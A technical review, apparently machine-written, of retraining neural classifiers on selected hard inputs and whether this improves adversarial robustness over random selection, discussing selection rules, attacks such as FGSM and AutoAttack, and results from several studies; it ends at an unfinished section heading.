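# Retraining neural networks on selected hard inputs: effects on adversarial robustness, and why random selection can do as well

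## Hard inputs, retraining and robustness: what is being asked

Retraining on hard inputs is a way to improve a trained neural network. Engineers gather inputs that the network gets wrong or is uncertain about, have people label them, and continue training with those inputs included. Software engineers treat this as part of testing, since the same inputs reveal faults. It is also closely related to active learning, in which researchers enlarge a training set a little at a time and use the network's outputs to choose what people label next.

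This practice raises two questions. The first is whether the retrained network also resists inputs that someone has deliberately altered to fool it, a property called adversarial robustness. The second is whether selecting inputs carefully works better than drawing them at random. Selection matters mainly because labels are expensive. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of images, took about nine years and more than 49,000 people in 167 countries.

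### The procedure step by step

Retraining starts with a trained classifier, which computes a probability for each class given an input and predicts the class with the highest probability. Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Exploring the Limitations of Active Learning*, give the example of a picture to which a network assigns probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.05 for "tiger".

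Suppose the network's owner has a pool of 10,000 new, unlabelled photographs and enough money to label 500 of them, which is the labelling budget. A selection rule gives every photograph in the pool a score, usually just by running the network on it. Human annotators then label the 500 photographs with the highest scores. Engineers retrain the network with the new labels and measure its accuracy on photographs not used in the retraining.

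*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the goal formally. Given a pool X and a budget b, the task is to find the subset S of b inputs for which the retrained network has the highest accuracy on the rest of the pool (X without S). No one can solve this problem directly, because the labels are unknown when the choice has to be made and an exact answer would require retraining the network once for every possible subset. A selection rule is a guess at the solution that takes little computation.

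Engineers commonly retrain a network by training it further on either S alone or S together with the original training set. The hard inputs make up all of the new training data in the first case but often only a small part of it in the second, so the same selection can have quite different effects. Active learning repeats the selection and training in steps. Hu and colleagues began with untrained networks and, for images of handwritten digits, added 500 labelled images per step until they had 10,000. *Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes retraining as active learning with a single stage, applied to an already trained network and to data not used in its training, so selection rules from either field can be used in the other.

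The case for choosing hard inputs is that a network learns little from easy ones. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A picture of a dog has a loss of −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, and a loss of about 0.92 if it gives only 0.40. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss, which approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so labeling an easy picture changes the network very little. Feng and colleagues make the same case geometrically, arguing that the most useful labels are for inputs near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the network's prediction switches from one class to another.

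This is a good argument about mistakes on inputs like those in the pool. It doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has altered, and it doesn't obviously extend to them.

### Selection rules

Uncertainty rules look only at the output probabilities p₁, …, p_N for the N classes. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and a high value marks an uncertain input. Margin is the highest probability minus the second highest, so here a low value marks an uncertain input. The DeepGini score of Feng and colleagues is

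ξ = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If we draw two classes independently at random using the model's output probabilities, ξ is the chance that they differ. For the dog picture, with output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the squares of the probabilities are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.815, so the score is 1 − 0.815 = 0.185. For a picture with output (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the squares are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.345 and give a score of 0.655. An engineer with money for only one label would spend it on the second picture. The score reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/N for N classes, only when all the classes are equally likely. For three classes, the maximum is 0.667.

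Feng and colleagues regard entropy as almost equivalent to their DeepGini score and prefer DeepGini because it needs no logarithms. Margin can give a different ranking. An output of (0.50, 0.50, 0) has a margin of zero, the most uncertain value possible, and a DeepGini score of 0.50. An output of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has a margin of 0.05 but a higher DeepGini score. Margin therefore ranks the first output as more uncertain, while DeepGini ranks the second higher because its probability is spread over three classes.

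Closeness to the decision boundary can also be measured in the space of inputs. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted label, and the size of that change approximates the distance to the boundary. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (2018) used this distance to select the inputs closest to the boundary for labeling. Although this method uses an attack to choose inputs, people can still label the unaltered images, and the network can then train on those.

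Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where a good set of tests runs as much of the program's code as possible. For a small digit classifier, Feng and colleagues found that 22 of 10,000 test images reached 84% coverage, the same as the whole set, after which coverage could not be used to rank the remaining images. Hu and colleagues therefore scored each input by the coverage it achieves alone. A finer version of the rule divides each neuron's range of outputs into k sections and counts the sections reached.

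*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, 2018) defines an input's surprise as the difference between the network's behaviour on that input and its behaviour on the training data. One version estimates how likely the behaviour is, given the training data, and another uses a distance. Kim wanted test inputs to be surprising but not excessively so, whereas Hu and colleagues took the inputs with the largest surprise values.

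Diversity rules choose inputs according to how varied they are as a set. The K-center rule, as Hu and colleagues applied it, divides the pool into K groups of similar inputs and takes the input at the centre of each. It may well choose inputs that the network already classifies easily, if they represent different parts of the pool. Some rules combine diversity with uncertainty. One groups inputs by their two most probable classes, in order, which gives 90 possible groups for ten classes. It then takes the inputs with the lowest margin from every group, so that one easily confused pair of classes doesn't fill the whole selection.

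Random selection gives every input in the pool the same chance of being chosen. It needs no scores, and the inputs it selects have, on average, the same make-up as the pool. Any other selection rule must give better results than random selection to justify the extra work.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The researchers found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error. The same change often made a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image too. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats the problem as typical of convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition. It illustrates the problem with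 two panda pictures that look identical to a person but receive different labels.

Let x be an input that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a valid input x′ that the network misclassifies and whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation size. For images, the most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a usual limit is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each pixel value may change by up to about 3% of its range. Another measure is the Euclidean length of the change. Robustness results depend on both the measure and ε, so they are hard to interpret unless both are stated.

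Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can do so much. Take a single linear unit with n weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the unit's output rises by εmn. No single value has moved by more than ε, but an image has thousands of them and the effects add up. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and it gave them a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

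x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the direction in which a change to the input raises the loss fastest. FGSM takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and, if the image has moved further than ε from the original, brings it back to the nearest point within that limit. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit.

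The FGSM results also show that uncertainty rules can miss inputs the network misclassifies. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An output with 97.6% on one class has a DeepGini score below 0.05, so a rule that selects the most uncertain inputs would rank images like these near the bottom.

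An attack that fails doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its reliance on cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the slope of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

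- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- the same method with a loss that does not vanish when the network is confident;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

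Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that always give the same output for the same input. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 89.48% under the first attack in AutoAttack and 0.00% under the second. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. It is a fixed procedure that does not adjust to the defence being tested, so an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence, can be stronger.

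### Adversarial training

The most established defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E denotes the average over inputs x and their labels y, and S is the set of permitted changes, for instance all those no larger than ε. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst loss low (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer takes a small batch of training inputs, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered inputs, and repeats with the next batch. Earlier altered inputs are not reused, because the weights have changed and the attack is run again.

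If the worst loss were low for every input, no permitted change could fool the network. This guarantee depends on how well the search finds the maximum, and it doesn't cover changes outside S. To check the search, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack based on gradients. Results for their own CIFAR-10 network support this fairly well, since AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The much larger drops for other networks show that resisting PGD is weaker evidence of robustness when a defence makes gradients uninformative. Mądry and colleagues' network still lost about half its accuracy under attack, from 87.14% on unaltered images.

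Adversarial training is a kind of training on hard inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to mining hard examples from all the noisy versions of an image, and also to active learning in which a simple rule, copying the original image's label, replaces the human annotator. To test how much the choice of noise matters, they trained a network on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% without the noise. A larger network trained on FGSM examples, regenerated against the current weights throughout training, had an error rate of 17.9%. Deliberate selection therefore clearly beat random selection among changes to an image, but this experiment did not test whether it also helps when choosing among images.

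### Four kinds of input and three kinds of test

"Retraining on hard inputs" can mean four things. Engineers may select clean inputs from the same source as the training data. They may select inputs after a distribution shift, when the data differ from what the network learned from. Among such shifts, Zhang and colleagues include images corrupted by noise, data from a later period, and changes in how common each class is. Engineers may also attack an earlier network once, store the resulting adversarial examples, and select from those. Or they may generate new adversarial examples at every step, as in adversarial training.

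The evaluation of DeepGini used a stored set of adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues ran four attacks against networks that already classified more than 90% of the original test images correctly, which left little room for visible improvement on those images. They split the resulting adversarial examples into two equal halves, ranked one half by each selection rule, and added the top 1% to 10% to the original training data. For one digit-recognition network, the largest addition was about 2,000 examples, compared with 60,000 ordinary training images. They then measured the retrained networks' accuracy on the other half, which also came from attacks on the networks before retraining.

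Three tests can be used to evaluate these activities. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. After a shift, those inputs should come from the new conditions. Accuracy on a stored set is the share of adversarial examples made against the network before retraining that the retrained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy under a fresh attack is the share of test inputs that the retrained network still classifies correctly when the attack targets it directly.

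| What the network trains on | Source of the labels | Test closest to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Selected clean inputs | Human annotators | Clean accuracy |
| Selected inputs after a natural shift | Human annotators | Accuracy on unaltered inputs from the new conditions |
| Selected examples from a stored adversarial set | Copied from the original inputs | Accuracy on the unused part of the set |
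| Adversarial examples remade at each step | Copied from the original inputs | Robust accuracy under a fresh attack |

A retrained network's robust accuracy can never be higher than its accuracy on a stored set of examples made against the old network, provided both use the same original inputs and the same limit ε on changes. It can be far lower. This is because a perfect attack on the new network could reuse the change that fooled the old one or choose any other permitted change. Real attacks are imperfect, so measured accuracy is sometimes higher on fresh examples than on stored ones. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made against the original network and 17.9% on fresh ones. The one-step attack had evidently missed changes that would have worked, so the fresh figure made the network look slightly more robust than it was.

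Some researchers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. Hu and colleagues by default attacked only inputs that the network already classified correctly. Robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. If retraining raises clean accuracy from 80% to 90% and the attack still succeeds half the time, robust accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, although the network is no more resistant to the attack.

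Any of the four kinds of training can be paired with any of the three tests, and whether retraining on hard inputs makes a network more robust depends on the pair. The literature uses "robustness" for several of these pairs. *DeepGini* uses the word in its subtitle based on accuracy on a stored set, while Hu and colleagues use it for resistance to attacks run against the newly trained network. The experiments below cover several of the pairs, starting with the selection of ordinary images and texts.

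## Selecting ordinary images and texts: accuracy rises, robustness does not follow

Labelling the images or texts a network is least sure about usually raises its clean accuracy more than labelling the same number at random, provided the network has already learned something. Much of the work on selection rules reports only this result. When Hu and colleagues attacked the trained networks in 2021, the advantage over random selection mostly disappeared.

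### An early result on clean accuracy

Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) made an early case for selecting inputs by uncertainty in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. They first trained a network on 10,000 images drawn at random, then repeatedly added 5,000 more and retrained it. They ran the process five times and reported the median accuracy.

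Their simplest rule selected the images whose highest class probability was lowest. Other rules used dropout, which switches off neurons at random. The researchers ran each image through the network 50 times with different neurons switched off and measured how much the predictions varied. If switching off a few neurons changes the prediction, the image probably lies close to a decision boundary.

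On Fashion-MNIST, two or three additions raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with random selection and 2.7 points with the best uncertainty rules. On CIFAR-10, the gains were about 7 and 9 points. The best rules therefore beat random selection by about 1.2 points on Fashion-MNIST and 2 points on CIFAR-10. The abstract reports these differences as improvements of "up to 80%" and "up to 29%", which are percentages of the gain from random selection.

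Ma and colleagues also used adversarial examples, but only to check whether their rules could pick out misclassified inputs. When they mixed FGSM examples with ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between the highest probability and a correct prediction rose from 0.44 to 0.87. A difference in the attacks would explain why this seems to conflict with the confident mistakes that Goodfellow and colleagues found. Ma and colleagues increased the change to each image only until the prediction flipped, which leaves the image just across the boundary, where a network tends to be uncertain. They judged the retrained networks by clean accuracy alone.

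### Fourteen rules against random selection

Four of the five people behind that work also took part in the 2021 study by Hu and colleagues, which compared 14 selection rules with random selection on five datasets. Hu and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks, using two network designs for each dataset. The image datasets were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The text datasets were film reviews from IMDb, news headlines from TagMyNews, and questions and answers from Yahoo! Answers. The text networks were LSTMs and GRUs, which read a text one word at a time.

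To compare a rule with random selection over a whole run, Hu and colleagues added up the differences in accuracy after every step:

D = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Rᵢ)

Aᵢ is the test accuracy after step i with data selected by the rule, and Rᵢ is the accuracy after the same step with randomly selected data. A run on CIFAR-10 had ten steps of 2,500 images, so DeepGini's score of +12.98 for VGG16, a standard convolutional network, means an average lead over random selection of about 1.3 points per step.

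Margin had the best average score, +28.59. MCP, which applies margin within each pair of likely classes, averaged +18.16. Both rules, and a version of margin that uses dropout, beat random selection on every network they were tried on. Eight of the 14 rules had negative averages, including DeepGini (−21.56) and entropy (−14.16).

The negative averages for DeepGini and entropy come mainly from the two digit networks. DeepGini scored −74.07 on one and −213.23 on the other, and entropy did about as badly. On the six networks for CIFAR-10, TagMyNews and Yahoo! Answers, DeepGini averages about +19 and margin about +22, which is hardly a difference. (For IMDb there are no separate scores for margin and DeepGini. It has only two classes, and with two classes these rules rank inputs in the same order as entropy.)

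The digit networks did badly in the first few steps, partly because an untrained network chose the first 500 images. Hu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain images are too hard for a poorly trained network to learn from. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with 10,000 random images. Retraining a network that already works is more like their experiment, so DeepGini's negative average is weak evidence against using it for that purpose.

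The results also depended on the type of data, so a selection rule that works on images may fail badly on text. LSA, the likelihood-based version of surprise, beat random selection on all four image networks but scored −385.71 and −359.77 on the two Yahoo! Answers networks.

### Attacks on the image networks

Hu and colleagues then ran three fresh attacks on the trained image networks:

- FGSM, with changes of at most 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 to each pixel value on CIFAR-10;
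- JSMA, which changes only a small share of the pixel values, choosing those with the most influence on the prediction;
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a change that is small and also causes a mistake, with a constant c that sets the balance between these two aims.

The largest FGSM limit is close to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the smallest is about a third of it. The table gives results for VGG16, trained on half of the 50,000 training images in every row except the last. The attack columns give the percentage of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeded, so lower is better.

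| Choice of training images | Accuracy score D | FGSM 0.01 | FGSM 0.02 | FGSM 0.03 | JSMA, 1% of values | C&W, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0 | 60.61 | 86.42 | 91.09 | 69.55 | 98.66 |
| Margin | +6.29 | 67.14 | 87.97 | 92.58 | 69.42 | 99.26 |
| DeepGini | +12.98 | 64.69 | 87.69 | 93.52 | 67.39 | 99.68 |
| MCP | +13.17 | 64.30 | 86.20 | 91.76 | 66.89 | 98.49 |
| DeepFool distance | +29.15 | 64.25 | 86.98 | 92.89 | 68.81 | 99.67 |
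| LSA | +8.97 | 57.94 | 84.43 | 92.72 | 65.43 | 99.46 |
| All training images | – | 56.27 | 71.19 | 77.48 | 59.55 | 96.75 |

Every rule in the table gave higher clean accuracy than random selection, but the ranking under attack was different. With FGSM at 0.01, the attack succeeded on 60.61% of inputs for random selection and 64.69% for DeepGini. LSA did better than random selection, at 57.94%, and the network trained on all the images did best, at 56.27%. At 0.03, LSA did worse than random selection.

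The DeepFool rule selects clean images near the decision boundary, so it should show whether selecting such images makes a network robust. It had the highest accuracy score of all 14 rules on VGG16. But Hu and colleagues tried nine combinations of attack and strength, and in eight of them its network was easier to attack than the one trained on randomly selected images.

Higher clean accuracy could make up for a higher attack success rate, but the accuracy gains here are too small for that. If VGG16 has a clean accuracy of 85% with random selection, its robust accuracy under FGSM at 0.01 is 85% × (1 − 0.6061), or about 33%. The DeepGini network would need a clean accuracy of about 95% to match that, but its average lead over random selection was only 1.3 points.

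Hu and colleagues concluded that no rule consistently produced more robust models than random selection, and the full VGG16 results support this conclusion. Each of the 14 rules did worse than random selection in at least two of the nine combinations. MCP did better in seven, but by less than three points each time. The figures are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, so differences this small may be due to chance.

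C&W succeeded on more than 96% of inputs for every network, including the one trained on all the data, which leaves almost no room to compare selection rules. C&W also has no fixed limit on the size of the change to an input, so its success rate doesn't give robust accuracy at a stated ε. A better comparison would report how large the changes had to be. Still, the result fits the near-zero robustness Guo and colleagues measured in networks trained only on clean data.

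Using all the training images made a larger difference than any selection rule. FGSM attacks at 0.02 succeeded between 84% and 88% of the time after training with the 14 rules, compared with 71% after full training. Across all four image networks, full training was more robust than active learning in 31 of 36 settings. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that active learning reduces robustness. But the fully trained networks also had more data, and the VGG16 trained on randomly selected images lost about as much robustness. Training on half the data probably explains most of the loss.

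They also calculated CLEVER scores, which estimate the smallest change that could fool a network, but these need more caution. When the size of a change was measured by the most that any pixel value changed, VGG16 scored 0.8053 with full training and 0.0057 with random selection. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average of 0.8 is impossible for a network that FGSM fools on 56% of inputs with changes of 0.01. Either the two measurements used different scales or the estimate failed.

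### Attacks on the text networks

An attacker can't change a word by a small fraction, so attacks on text make substitutions. Hu and colleagues used PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which alters one or two letters in a word, for instance changing "world" to "wor1d".

On TagMyNews, full training no longer had a clear advantage. Synonym attacks succeeded on 82.11% of inputs for the fully trained LSTM and 81.23% for the one trained on randomly selected headlines. Letter-change attacks succeeded less often on the fully trained LSTM, at 65.57% compared with 67.20%. The GRU showed the same pattern, and every gap was under two percentage points.

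On this dataset, entropy, LSA and DSA (the distance-based version of surprise) all had lower attack success rates than random selection for both networks and both attacks. The advantage ranged from 0.25 to 4.9 points for entropy and from 1.2 to 6.25 points for LSA. The general conclusion that no rule is consistently better than random therefore holds across images and text together, but not for this dataset alone.

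Even so, clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On TagMyNews, entropy gave clearly higher clean accuracy than random selection, while LSA and DSA gave slightly lower accuracy, yet all three rules made the networks somewhat harder to attack. On VGG16, entropy raised accuracy a little but made the network easier to attack with FGSM at all three strengths.

### Does more data bring more robustness?

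Hu and colleagues also claim that robustness grows with the amount of training data. To test this, they kept adding data selected by entropy or neuron coverage, then attacked VGG16 with JSMA at its weakest setting and the TagMyNews LSTM with synonym attacks. The attacks succeeded less often as the training set grew. VGG16 needed more than 60% of the data to be as robust as when trained on all of it, and the LSTM needed about 35%.

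The VGG16 table supports the claim only for the weaker attacks. Training on the full set instead of a random half reduced the success rate of FGSM at 0.02 by 15 points and that of JSMA by 10, but that of C&W by only about two. More data apparently made successful changes harder to find with quick methods, but a more thorough search still found them for nearly every input.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, because with enough data, the networks trained in steps became more robust than the fully trained network despite having seen fewer examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that training in steps helps because the network goes over the earliest selections many more times.

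That may be right, but their experiment doesn't isolate it. A network retrained after every step may also receive more total training than one trained once on everything, and the comparison doesn't include random selection at these larger budgets. A fair test would add random data in the same steps and hold total training fixed. If the network trained on random data also overtook full training, the gain would come from the schedule rather than the selection rule. The TagMyNews results at the smaller budget are weak evidence for this, since random selection was already slightly more robust than full training against synonym attacks.

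Hu and colleagues propose training in steps as an effective way to increase robustness, but the effect is too small to justify that claim. Even with the most data, JSMA succeeded against VGG16 on more than half of the inputs while changing at most 1% of the values in each image.

### Newer selection methods

More recent work has mostly tried to improve selection by combining uncertainty with diversity, to avoid selecting many near-copies of the same hard image. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm that starts with random subsets of the pool, combines and alters them over many rounds, and favours subsets with a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity. It represents each image as a list of numeric features and measures diversity as the volume these lists span, which is almost zero for near-identical images.

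The DeepGD paper retrained networks on the original training data plus 300 selected images. A ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10 gained 2.50 points of accuracy with DeepGD, 2.03 with the best competing rule and 0.74 with DeepGini alone. DeepGD had the largest gain on all six pairs of dataset and network. However, the paper compared DeepGD with random selection only for finding mistakes, not for retraining, so its accuracy gain over random selection is unknown.

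Their test also favours whichever rule finds the most mistakes, because they selected the 300 images from the same test set they then used to measure accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 images, learning those 300 could raise accuracy by up to 3 points, which is more than the gain for ResNet20. DeepGD also came first on a second test, which used rotated, sheared, zoomed, blurred, and brighter or darker versions of the test images, including versions of the 300. Neither test measures adversarial robustness, because even the changes in the second were fixed in advance rather than chosen to fool the retrained network.

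*A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) measures diversity with a vision-language model, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. The model can match an image to short descriptions such as "standard poodle". The method, concept-based diversity (CBD), gives each image its ten closest descriptions and calculates the entropy of all the descriptions in the selected set, which is high when the set covers many concepts evenly. CBD fills the first tenth of the budget with the lowest-margin images, then goes through the rest in order of increasing margin and keeps an image only if it raises the entropy.

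They report each gain as a share of the largest gain available:

gain = (accuracy after retraining − original accuracy) / (accuracy after retraining on all candidates − original accuracy)

Gain here is a method's increase in accuracy as a percentage of the increase from labelling every candidate image. If labelling them all would raise accuracy by 2 points, a gain of 80% is 1.6 points. With a labelling budget of 10%, CBD had a gain of 86% on CIFAR-10 and margin selection had 50%. On ImageNet the figures were 33% and 20%.

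The experiments have no plain random baseline. The closest is a version of the method that fills the first tenth of the budget at random and then selects for diversity. Its gains at the same budget were 37% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on ImageNet. CBD clearly beat this version, but the experiments don't show how large its advantage over random selection is. The partly random version did slightly better than margin on ImageNet at the two largest budgets.

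Retraining on more hard images sometimes produced a less accurate network. On CIFAR-10, the gain from selecting by margin fell from 73% with a 5% labeling budget to 47% with a 20% budget. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute such drops to forgetting, in which new training undoes what the network had learned. They evaluate the retrained networks by clean accuracy, and none of their five research questions concerns attacks.

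Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, start from the problem that networks can be confidently wrong. They save copies of the network during training and select 30 of them using neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the weights for different classes spread out at nearly equal angles. They rank an input high if its predicted probabilities differ a lot between the copies and the final network gives it a low margin.

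This could in principle catch some mistakes that a rule like DeepGini would rank near the bottom. Liu and colleagues report improvements over competing rules of 1.5% to 16.6% on a score for how early misclassified inputs appear in the ranking, and 4.9% to 20.6% on a version for small budgets. A higher score on either means annotators find mistakes sooner, but neither measures accuracy after retraining or resistance to a fresh attack.

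## Retraining on stored adversarial examples: large gains on a narrow test

Retraining a network on adversarial examples can raise its accuracy on similar examples by much more than the one or two percentage points that careful selection adds on clean images. Four groups of researchers have altered images to make a trained network fail, stored the results, retrained the network on some of them and tested it on others. The largest gains exceed 80 points. But all four groups made their test images before the retraining, with the same methods as the training images, and none reports attacking the network again afterward. The gains show that a network can learn to classify a fixed collection of altered images, but they are weak evidence about its robust accuracy.

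### DeepGini's retraining experiment

Feng and colleagues attacked eight networks with FGSM, JSMA, C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. For LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, 12 hours of attacks on 10,000 test images produced 39,705 adversarial examples. As described earlier, they ranked half of these examples, added up to 10% of that half to the original training data, and measured accuracy on the other half.

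They report that the examples DeepGini ranks highest improved the networks more than those that neuron coverage ranks highest. Neuron coverage is a weak baseline, since it sometimes did worse than random selection when they compared how quickly each rule finds misclassified images. They describe no random baseline for the retraining experiment.

The coverage rules also did well on this test. After retraining with the first 10% of the ranked examples, four coverage rankings gave average accuracies of 83% to 85% across the eight networks, so DeepGini could beat them by at most 17 points. The original networks had presumably misclassified most of the stored examples. If so, most of the gain came from adding adversarial examples, regardless of which rule selected them.

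The two halves may also share original images. Four attacks on 10,000 images give about four versions of each image, and Feng and colleagues say only that they split the examples evenly. If they split the examples at random and then drew the additions at random, about 5% of all the examples would go into training. The chance that the training data include another version of a given test image would then be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This overlap is too small to explain the gains, but it makes the test slightly easier.

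### Six orderings on five datasets

In *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022) compared random selection with neuron coverage and the two surprise rules, LSA and DSA, on German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes) and natural scenes (Intel, six classes). In the journal version, which has the same title, Durán and colleagues (2023) added DeepGini, entropy and three more datasets.

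In both versions, the researchers first trained a network on clean images. They attacked a small part of the training set, added the altered images to the original ones, and used a selection rule to put the whole collection in order. They then retrained the network on the first part of this order, trying 20 different amounts of data. There were three set-ups:

- training a new network from random weights on clean and adversarial images;
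- continuing from the original weights on clean and adversarial images;
- continuing from the original weights on adversarial images alone.

The test set contained every clean test image and one altered copy of each. The early version of the paper used FGSM for all the altered images, and the journal version divided them equally among FGSM, BIM and C&W.

In the early version, Durán and colleagues recommended the second set-up with DSA. On GTSRB, it raised accuracy on the mixed test set from 58.9% to 95.3%, using 39.6% of the available inputs. On Intel, it raised accuracy from 47.7% to 69.5%, using 83.7% of the inputs. These are gains of 36.4 and 21.8 percentage points. Durán and colleagues describe them as improvements of 61.8% and 45.7%, which are relative to the starting accuracy.

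Random ordering reached 93.6% on GTSRB with all the inputs and 68.6% on Intel with 93.5% of them, about 95% of DSA's gain on both datasets. Some of the remaining difference may be due to chance. On GTSRB, neuron coverage also did best with all the inputs, so it used the same training images as random ordering, but it scored 92.7%. That 0.9-point difference came from either the order of the images or chance, and it is as large as DSA's lead over random ordering on Intel.

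The share of inputs used is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers picked whichever of the 20 amounts tried gave the highest accuracy on the test set itself. A better comparison holds the number of inputs fixed. With 5,000 inputs on the GTSRB traffic signs, DSA gave 86% accuracy and random ordering 82%. With 3,000 inputs on the Intel scenes, the difference was much smaller, with 59.5% for DSA and 59.0% for random ordering.

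Using adversarial images instead of clean ones mattered more than which adversarial images were used. When Durán and colleagues retrained on adversarial traffic signs alone, 3,500 images in random order gave 89.8%, more than the best 5,000 inputs from the mixed collection. Random order did better here than the other three orderings.

The table gives the journal version's results for the second set-up. Accuracy is measured on the mixed test set, and the percentages in brackets are the share of inputs at which it peaked.

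| Dataset | Before retraining | Entropy ordering | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 84.8% | 96.1% (35%) | 94.0% (84%) |
| Intel | 68.7% | 74.0% (74%) | 73.8% (98%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 64.3% (55%) | 64.1% (60%) |
| MNIST | 97.7% | 99.1% (25%) | 98.7% (100%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.4% | 90.9% (75%) | 89.2% (65%) |

Durán and colleagues conclude that uncertainty rules make the best selections, because one of them came first, or within 0.1 points of first, in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and set-up. One of these rules, entropy, beat random ordering in 14 of the 15. This consistency suggests a real advantage, but the median lead was only 0.2 points. In the remaining combination, CIFAR-10 with adversarial images alone, random ordering was the best of the six methods and beat entropy by 1.7 points.

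The gains are much smaller than in the early version. The best result in this set-up is 11.3 points above the starting accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 36.4 before, and 5.3 points above it on Intel, compared with 21.8. The attacks were evidently weaker. Half of the test set is clean, so the original network's accuracy of 84.8% on GTSRB means that it classified at least 69.6% of the altered images correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the clean ones. On MNIST, the minimum is 95.4%. Most of these altered images are not adversarial examples, because the network classified them correctly.

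Neither version reports accuracy separately for the clean and altered halves of the test set, so it is also unclear how much of the gain comes from each. If clean accuracy did not change, an overall gain of 36.4 points means a gain of 72.8 points on the altered images. That second figure would be lower if clean accuracy rose and higher if it fell.

In both versions, all of the attacks target the original network, before retraining. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2023), one of the three referees pointed out that adversarial examples depend on the target network and asked for a clearer account of how the researchers had made the training examples, but none asked for an attack on the retrained network.

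### A learned ranking that often loses to random selection

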